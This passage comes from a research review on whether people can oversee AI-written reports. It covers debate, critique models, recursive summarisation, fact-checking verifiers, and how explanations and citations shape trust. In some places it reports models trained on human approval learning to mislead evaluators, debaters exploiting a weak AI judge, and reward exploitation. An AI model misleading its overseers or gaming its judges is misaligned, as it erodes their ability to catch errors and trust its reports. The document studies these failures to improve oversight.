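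When the article was hidden, judges generally did better after a debate than when answering alone, although the weakest judge gained nothing. Every judge did best by reading the article. On tasks with no hidden article, debate helped little or not at all. On the text tasks in this group, the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse after a debate. Most of the benefit of debate in these experiments seems to have come from giving judges evidence they lacked.

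Kenton and colleagues also tested a situation closer to everyday use of AI, in which the consultant argues for the answer it considers right. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore have scored 88%, so a reviewer's accuracy can look good only because the system under review is usually right. The actual judges were about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped them catch more of the wrong choices but also made them reject more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy on the article tasks fell.

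### Training for approval

In most of these experiments, someone was told to defend a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead asked, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, can make the model more misleading when nobody intends it to.

Unlike the judges above, these evaluators had the source. For the QuALITY questions, 35 people recruited through a freelancing site saw the passage, the question, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), which would take about fifteen minutes to read. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came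 from the model before or after the training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

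Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, because people used the full three minutes before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

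The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The experiment also doesn't show that people with ample time to read the passage would be misled, and results from QuALITY's untimed readers suggest that most wouldn't be. But the raters of deep research reports described earlier had far more to check than Wen and colleagues' evaluators, although they also had more time.

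### Critics, and judges who check them

Two studies from 2026 use much stronger models and have no hidden story. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), one model, the proposer, solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. Another copy of the model acts as critic and may agree or disagree. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution throughout, then judges whether the solution is correct.

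Elasky and colleagues compared this with a proposer who defends its solution without a critic. They measured performance by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tried:

- With Qwen3.5-122B as debater and Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the score rose by 14.0 points, or 7.3 with simpler instructions.
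- With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it rose by 14.0 points.
- With Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, it rose by 15.7 points.

In these pairs, judges also approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution much less often and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Since both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The researchers also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

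The second condition is a serious problem for text-only review. A judge can check a critic's objection to a program by working through an example. But if a critic says that Lindqvist's patients were still taking velotrine, a committee member without the paper cannot check this and can only decide whom to believe.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, and earlier work with trained debaters also suggests that rebuttals add little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with *double consultancy*, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer and the two don't respond to each other. On the easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after debate, 82.2% after double consultancy and 73.5% after hearing one consultant. On harder questions, the figures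 were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from hearing someone argue for each answer. Replies may matter more when people are debating, since the human judges in the 2023 study sometimes erred by stopping after one round.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, a participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve with a single consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

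That is good evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. But 57.6% isn't much better than guessing, and is far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached when software verified the quotes. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, but it fits with the poor results for arguments without quotes in 2024. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, their own statistical test gives p = 1.0 for that change, so it is not evidence of an effect.

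Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same question and the researchers weighted their votes. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The performance of AI judges matters because developers who train models through debate would probably use them for most of the judging. In their review of other 2026 research, Carro and colleagues describe one project in which debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge.

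### From stories to literature reviews

An ordinary AI-written review lacks four things that the QuALITY experiments supplied.

In these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers and knows that one is right, so a judge who catches someone lying for the first can pick the second. The hospital committee doesn't have two such answers to choose from. If it asked two debaters whether velotrine prevents migraine in adults, yes or no, neither would be defending the accurate answer, which is that Harker found a benefit in a narrow group of women and Brandt's larger trial found none. Rejecting a sentence in a review doesn't tell the committee what should replace it.

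The second is a single short source that both sides have read. The 500 characters of quotes that two debaters could show in a round were 1.8% of the story, but they would be less than 0.02% of the source material for a review that drew on 60 papers of 50,000 characters each. A story is also the final authority on what happens in it, so it is primary evidence for every question the judges faced, and nothing in these experiments resembles the error in Osei's paper.

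The quotes in these experiments were also guaranteed to be genuine. Software can verify a quote only if it has the text, which may be behind a paywall. Many AI-written reviews paraphrase their sources and give the reader a citation instead of a passage. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The judges who did worst were those who saw only arguments, and a reader of a review without quotes is in the same position.

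The last is an honest opponent. In the QuALITY debates, the researchers always assigned someone to argue for the right answer. The reader of a review usually hears from one author, as in consultancy, and may be less suspicious than the judges, who knew that the consultant would be wrong half the time. If a second AI system criticised the review but shared the first one's mistakes, neither would argue for the right answer.

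Real overseers have some advantages over the judges in these experiments. A neurologist reading a review of migraine drugs already knows something about the subject, which no one could when judging questions about an unfamiliar science fiction story. A committee can also postpone its decision while someone obtains a paper. The experiments made half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, whereas a good AI system may be wrong much less often. Overseers would then see fewer errors, but Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that they might not notice the ones that remain.

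## Experiments in which overseers read summaries of the sources

In the debate experiments, the judge depended on passages someone else had picked. An overseer could instead read a shortened version of the whole source, with an AI system summarising it piece by piece and people checking each piece. Wu and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2021 with entire books, mostly fiction. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, so it couldn't read a whole book at once.

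### Summarising the summaries

The procedure, recursive summarisation, is a simple form of task decomposition, which breaks a task too big to evaluate into smaller ones that people can manage.

1. Software cuts the book into passages of about 450 words. An average book yields about 200.
2. The model summarises each passage in 100 words or fewer. It also sees its summaries of the preceding passages, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
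3. Software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in turn. This leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book.
4. The model summarises those in groups of up to eight, and repeats this until only one summary is left. Most books take four rounds in all.

The result is a tree, with the book's text at the bottom and the final summary at the top. People trained the model by writing example summaries and then choosing the better of two summaries it produced. In every round, they judged a summary only against the text the model had been given to summarize. This was a passage from the book at the bottom of the tree and a batch of the model's own summaries at every higher level.

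Rating this way takes far less time. Wu and colleagues' raters needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as they needed for a single step. In the time it took to collect 100,000 examples and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Each reader wrote a summary, then scored the model's summaries and the other reader's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, so Wu and colleagues claim that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were much worse than people's.

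The final summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one round to the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that each important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round. Its chance of surviving four rounds is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Raters checking a single round would see the model keep about 90% of the important details, even though the final summary would omit about a third of them.

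### How an error climbs the tree

Wu and colleagues found one such error in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the short passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". They don't report how far up the tree this sentence got. If it had gone all the way, the raters would have faced something like this:

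- At the bottom, the rater has the same short passage as the model. Someone who knows the novel might object, but the passage doesn't settle the question.
- One level up, the rater has a dozen summaries, one of which contains a marriage proposal. Of two candidate summaries, one mentions the proposal and the other leaves it out. The instructions penalise leaving out important events, so the rater should prefer the one with the error.
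- At the top, the rater has a few summaries about a courtship and marks the final version as accurate. Compared with its input, it is.

None of these raters has done a bad job.

An omitted detail is even harder to catch than a false one. Suppose a model summarises Harker's migraine trial in this way and leaves out that the trial enrolled only a narrow group of women. The next rater reads that velotrine beat placebo in the trial and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. To raters at that level and above, "velotrine prevents migraine attacks in adults" looks like a fair summary.

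Sometimes the final summary misses something important even though no step in producing it was faulty. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the book leaves out its main theme. The same could happen in a literature review. If twelve trials of velotrine each reported one patient with liver inflammation, a summary of any one trial could reasonably leave that patient out, but the hospital committee would want to know about all twelve.

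Wu and colleagues also found that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, and the quality of these summaries fell towards the top of the tree. They suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have reduced the accumulated error. They didn't try it, partly because it would have complicated their software and made the raters' task harder. It would probably have helped most where the summaries were obviously incoherent. The marriage proposal reads well, so a rater would have had no particular reason to look it up.

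### Tracing a claim back down

Wu and colleagues point out that the tree lets anyone who has it trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the book. The reader finds which summary one level down contains the fact, then repeats the search until they reach the original passage. At the maximum lengths in this experiment, that takes at most about 5,000 words of reading, or a twentieth of a typical book.

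One of the published examples shows how this could be useful. In a summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies in a crash but later turns up at a wedding. A reader without the book can tell that something is wrong and could use the tree to find the passage about the crash. In the novel, the girl who dies is Mo's friend Finn, who watches over her own family as a ghost. People who had read the book rated this summary 2 out of 7.

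Tracing the marriage proposal would be less conclusive. It leads to the passage where someone asks to marry the character, which seems to confirm the summary unless the reader continues to the rest of the chapter. A theme such as growing resentment can't be traced to a single passage.

The tree also helps overseers catch some omissions. An overseer who reads the 20 or so summaries from the second round, about 3,000 words at most, can see what the model dropped after that round. To find what it dropped in the first two rounds, the overseer has to read the first-round summaries or, in the worst case, the book itself.

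### Raters with an AI critic

A rater might notice more with help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, another OpenAI project, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of summaries. Their raters were better placed than most of those in the book experiment because they had the original text, which was a story, encyclopaedia entry or web article of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. They also had a question about one aspect of the text and a summary that answered the question.

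The raters had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit any of them. Some summaries came from the model and some from people. People also wrote a third group of deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded what the flaw was.

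| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Raters' average score for those summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Raters' objections to misleading summaries that the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The share of their objections that were valid hardly changed (last row), which suggests that they weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote. Most of the critiques were about something missing from the summary.

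Many of the extra flaws were minor, however, and raters missed more than half of the planted flaws even with the source text, the critiques and unlimited time. Saunders and colleagues consider the task fairly easy for people, taking no more than about ten minutes per summary, so these results give little reason to expect that a busy overseer will catch most flaws just by having the source.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their model could detect flaws that it didn't state. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers first selected the one that it rated as less likely to be flawed. They then made a separate selection, in which the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the summary with the less serious criticism was kept. The model's ratings picked out better summaries than its critiques did, by about the same margin for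 larger models as for smaller ones. This suggests that the model had information about quality that didn't reach the raters.

Part of the gap may have arisen because the model learned to recognise the writing style of careless summarisers, without detecting any particular flaw that it could have described. The gap appeared for a type of logic puzzle but was reversed for addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

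### Judgements by people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues' readers gave overall scores, which don't show how many statements in a summary were false. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) counted the false statements. They hired 14 people who between them had already read 26 recently published books for pleasure, and had five AI models summarise each book. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged each claim, with the full text available to search, and commented on each summary as a whole.

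All five models summarized the books with a version of the recursive method. Three processed the text in small pieces, as GPT-3 had, while the other two processed 100,000 tokens or more at a time.

| Model | Tokens per piece | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries that readers criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
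| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 65.4% |

Readers couldn't verify the remaining claims. About 8% of all claims were unfaithful, and just four of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo had the same share of faithful claims, but readers complained of omissions in far more of GPT-4-Turbo's summaries. Someone who checked only the claims would have missed this difference. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events.

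These judgements seem fairly reliable. When a second reader checked 115 claims from two of the books, the two readers agreed on 91% of them. Judging was also quick, because the readers already knew the books. All five summaries of a book took about 11 hours on average, or between five and six minutes a claim. Someone who hadn't read the book would also have to spend about 12 hours reading it, as Wu and colleagues' raters did.

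Kim and colleagues then tested whether AI models could replace the readers, using 723 claims from seven of the books, of which 69 were unfaithful. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims the model flags with the share of its flagged claims that are unfaithful, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3 Opus, given the entire book, had the highest score, at only 0.58. A model would get that score if, for example, it flagged 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and 29 faithful ones.

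Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo with different amounts of evidence. It scored 0.17 with only the claim, 0.26 with the quotes that human readers had picked as evidence, and 0.39 with the whole book. The score with quotes is disappointing for verified quotes, because these were genuine passages chosen by honest people who knew the book. Kim and colleagues found that the quotes often gave too little context to someone who hadn't read the book. Many used "he" or "she" where the claim had a name. Claims about a book's themes or style were harder still, and one reader said that for these "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

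Quotes had helped AI judges in the debate experiments, but debaters chose those quotes to convince a judge who couldn't see the story, whereas the readers in *FABLES* recorded theirs as evidence for judgements they had already made. An AI system that supplies quotes with its report would probably do better to choose them for someone who hasn't read the source.

### What has changed since 2024

Many current models can take in a whole book at once, so developers no longer need to split it up. Claude 3 Opus could already do this with nearly all the books in *FABLES*, and its summaries were the most faithful. But summarising a book in one pass produces no intermediate summaries, so an overseer can't trace a claim down through a tree of them, as Wu and colleagues intended. Long inputs also led Claude 3 Opus to give too much weight to the book's ending in at least a fifth of its summaries, according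 to readers.

Automatic checkers have improved, though by how much is hard to judge. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a summary of a long stretch of a novel contained false statements. Half of the summaries contained them, so guessing would score about 50%. On texts of around 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%, GPT-5.2-chat 74% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 83%. With only 100 summaries at this length, each figure could be off by eight or nine points. A majority vote among the three models scored 82%, no better than DeepSeek alone, which fits the earlier point that a second AI system's agreement can add little.

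The scores aren't comparable with those from *FABLES*, where models judged single claims from ordinary summaries. In *LongNovel*, AI models had planted many of the errors by rewriting accurate summaries, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. None of the eight types of error in the test was an omission, and one mistake checkers made was to condemn an accurate summary for leaving out something minor.

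Other recent work gives reasons to be careful with automatic scores. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found that an AI judge rated summaries as more faithful than people did. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that between 15% and 67% of the sentences in book-length summaries were faithful, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Readers in *FABLES* reported far higher faithfulness for models of a similar generation, and the scoring method may explain some of the difference. According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), studies disagree on whether AI judges match human ones, and human ratings of long summaries may not be reproducible.

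Omissions are getting more attention, particularly in medicine, where hospitals have begun using AI models to summarise patients' records. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five false statements. They point out that to find an omission, a checker has to read the whole record, decide what is important, and see whether the summary covers it.

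Their tool learned from 5,000 hospital stays which sentences in the notes clinicians include when they write the summary themselves. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include. An AI model then checks which of them the AI-written summary doesn't cover, and the tool shows those to the clinician. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary.

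Lin and colleagues tested the tool on 25 hospital stays. Two doctors reviewed its top ten suggestions for each summary. They had the complete notes but did not know which system had made each suggestion. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on an AI model to decide what was important. An overseer with this tool reads ten sentences instead of a whole record.

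The doctors judged only what the two systems suggested, so the test doesn't show how many omissions both systems missed. Because the tool learned from what clinicians usually write down, it may be weakest on the things they tend to leave out. The tool also searches only the record it already has, which is a problem for literature reviews. It could find the enrolment conditions in Harker's paper, but it would miss Brandt's trial unless someone had added that trial to the sources.

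## Experiments in which reviewers can consult the sources

As part of the DeepFact project, Huang and colleagues had specialists check a research report in their own field with the literature open to them, which none of the experiments described so far had done. The specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the test claims that had known answers.

### Specialists working alone

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and all had published in their area as first authors. Huang and colleagues preferred students to professors because senior researchers in a pilot knew the fine details less well. Each specialist wrote six research questions on topics they knew well. Three deep research systems answered the questions, and the specialist picked the report from each system that they felt most confident about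 checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies five specialists.

Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to the report's conclusions or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful.

Among these they hid 143 test claims. They made 120 of the claims by altering a genuine sentence so that it was wrong. For example, one report said that about one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries an antibiotic resistance gene in typical soils affected by people, and the altered version said one in 300. The other 23 were narrow factual statements that their cited sources supported. The specialists knew that the set contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

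The questions had to be answerable from public papers, datasets and official reports. Huang and colleagues don't say which search tools the specialists used when working alone, but the task was to judge each claim against the wider literature.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, a score of 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims were wrong, a reviewer who rejected all of them unread would have scored 84%. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the errors, which makes the 60% detection rate assumed in the earlier spot-check arithmetic realistic. They were highly confident in their answers.

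The experts weren't rushing. The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, and this first round accounted for 65.5% of the expert time on the test set. If all 400 hours had gone into the test set's 621 claims, the first round would have taken about 25 minutes per claim. The true figure is probably lower, because the total includes in-house work on another 323 claims.

The pilot gives some idea of what went wrong. Reviewers' expertise was very narrow. For example, a researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about language models that retrieve documents. A second reviewer helped less than one might expect, because reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. Reviewers' attention also faded, and those who had been careful with the first few claims did worse as the session went on.

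### Auditing an AI verifier

Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists help from an AI verifier, which searched the literature and judged each claim. Where its verdict differed from the specialist's, the specialist read its reasons and evidence and decided whether they were stronger than the case for the existing verdict. The specialists were told that both they and the verifier had made mistakes, but not how accurate the verifier was. Over three rounds, each with a better verifier, the specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9%.

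Huang and colleagues break down how individual verdicts changed. The figures match the first round of auditing.

| Specialist alone | Verifier | Specialist after the audit | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

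The verifier was right on 72.8% of these claims, so a specialist who always adopted its verdicts would have scored the same. By auditing its verdicts, the specialists did better than they or the verifier did alone. When the verifier was right and they were wrong, they accepted its correction 80% of the time. When it was wrong and they were right, they kept their own verdict 83% of the time, though this figure is based on only 23 claims.

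The verifier still did some harm, lowering the specialists' accuracy from 59% to 49% on the claims it got wrong, but their accuracy rose from 62% to 92% on the claims it got right.

The fourth row is the most troubling for anyone relying on this method. The specialist and the verifier both misjudged 16 of the 143 claims, and the audit corrected none of them. The procedure raises a dispute only when the two disagree, so it couldn't easily have caught these shared mistakes without a better verifier.

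Auditing was much quicker than checking from scratch. The three audit rounds together took 34.5% of the expert time. On the same generous assumption of 400 hours, the first audit took about 14 minutes per disputed claim and the later ones took seven or eight. Huang and colleagues also calculated that if the specialists had audited a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy would have been 89.5%. Auditing a random quarter would have given 76.2%.

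### How far to trust the 90.9%

By the last round the specialists could have considered the same claim four times, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without a verifier. Some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the claims or from knowing the reports better. The 16 shared mistakes are evidence against this only if the specialists looked at those claims again, which they may not have done. If they did look again and were improving by themselves, they should have fixed a few.

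The errors were also mostly artificial. Huang and colleagues chose this method because it's much easier to confirm that an alteration has made a sentence wrong than to establish from scratch whether a claim is true. When shown the answers a month later, the specialists agreed with 142 of the 143. The planted errors do resemble some that AI systems make unprompted. One report said that positive emotions such as hope correlated with students' engagement at 0.798. The figure was genuine, but the study had measured positive and negative emotions together. Of the claims that nobody had altered, 27% turned out to be unsupported, a far lower share than among the test claims, so a reviewer who rejected all the unaltered claims would have been wrong about most of them.

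Five PhD students are too few to show how specialists in general would do. They were probably better placed than most reviewers, since they had written the questions and chosen the reports. They judged one sentence at a time, so the experiment didn't test for omissions.

Some evidence suggests that the low score isn't unique to these five. Huang and colleagues ran their verifier on 200 claims that experts had labelled definitely correct or definitely incorrect in an earlier dataset, and it disagreed with 90 of the labels. Specialists rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either answer and agreed with the verifier on 28. However, the specialists were allowed to use AI tools, which may have steered them towards the verifier's answers.

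### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

DeepFact's verifier gave the specialists a verdict, an argument and evidence together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Si, Goyal and colleagues had already separated them in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), with easier material and laypeople.

Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that software could find for each claim. A third saw, instead of the paragraphs, a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from them of why the claim was true or false. Since players had written the claims from Wikipedia, the paragraphs were close to primary evidence, and the explanation was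 secondary.

Overall, people were right 59% of the time when they saw only the claim, 73% when they also had the paragraphs and 74% when they also had the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. Accuracy with the two kinds of help differs when the results are split by whether ChatGPT had judged the claim correctly, which it did 78% of the time.

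| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

People did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who caught a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

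Someone who believed every explanation would have scored 78%, but participants scored 74%, so their review made the AI system's verdicts slightly less accurate. The DeepFact specialists, by contrast, improved on their verifier. They knew the subject, had already committed to an answer and had far more time, but we can't tell from Si and colleagues' results which of these differences matters most.

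Explanations would look even better with a more accurate AI system. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people with explanations would be more accurate than people with paragraphs whenever the system was right more than about 70% of the time. But that advantage would come entirely from claims the system got right. An overseer's job is to catch the claims it got wrong, and people with paragraphs were clearly better at that.

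The last row is the closest to what deep research reports offer, and its result is discouraging. People who had both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the paragraphs. When the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Si and colleagues conclude only that adding the explanation brought no clear benefit.

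Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind project, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for fact-checking. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust better matched its reliability when it displayed only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

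### Explanations that nobody can check

An overseer may also see a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before giving an answer, and may be tempted to treat it as a process record. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether the trace helps people judge an answer they have no other way to check. They showed 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

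| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw the answer alone, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. These figures contradict the paper's claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust. Explanations made people accept more answers, but most of the extra ones were right.

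Reviewers judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw two-sided arguments, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could be due to chance. Even the best groups were right only 60.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted the AI system's answer 87% of the time, although their judgements were right only 56% of the time. Of the four kinds of explanation, people most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the system had reached its answer. A different model had written that argument afterwards, so it couldn't have shown them how the system reached its answer.

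### Do people open the citations?

Reviewers in these experiments were either shown the evidence or given none, whereas readers of a real report get links and have to decide whether to follow them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real ones with random ones from other people's questions.

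People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that they still raised it.

In one study, people checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. This may overstate how much they read, because Ding and colleagues recorded checks through mouse movements, and hovering over a citation was enough to display its web address. People had less trust in the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because they may have checked the answers that already looked doubtful.

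That study measured trust but not whether the answers were right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *FABLES*, measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links. The links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. People could open them but were asked not to search for anything else.

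| What people saw with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI system whether or not it was right. Links helped both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. But when the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit. Si and colleagues found a similar result with paragraphs instead of links.

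A few of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People agreed with these explanations less often than with consistent wrong ones, but still 70% of the time. Only three questions had such explanations, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Readers didn't need a source to notice that 213 is about half of 430, but most missed or ignored the contradiction.

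Links also made people more confident. For wrong answers without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when links were present. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link, and people opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases that included them.

In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud on video calls while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources in 64% of the cases where they had them. Being watched probably made them more diligent, so experiments in which a researcher watches the reviewer may overstate how carefully people review reports when no one is watching.

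### Access, use and skill

In Kim and colleagues' study, when the AI system was wrong and links were available, people who opened at least one link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none. A quarter of people opened a link, so overall accuracy was about 27%. As a rough estimate, accuracy would have risen to 37% if everyone had opened a link and done as well as those who did.

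That is probably optimistic, because people who chose to open links may already have been more careful or suspicious. Most people who opened a relevant source still gave the wrong answer. They spent about two minutes on each question, so some may have opened a page without finding the relevant line. Requiring reviewers to click on every citation would not solve this problem.

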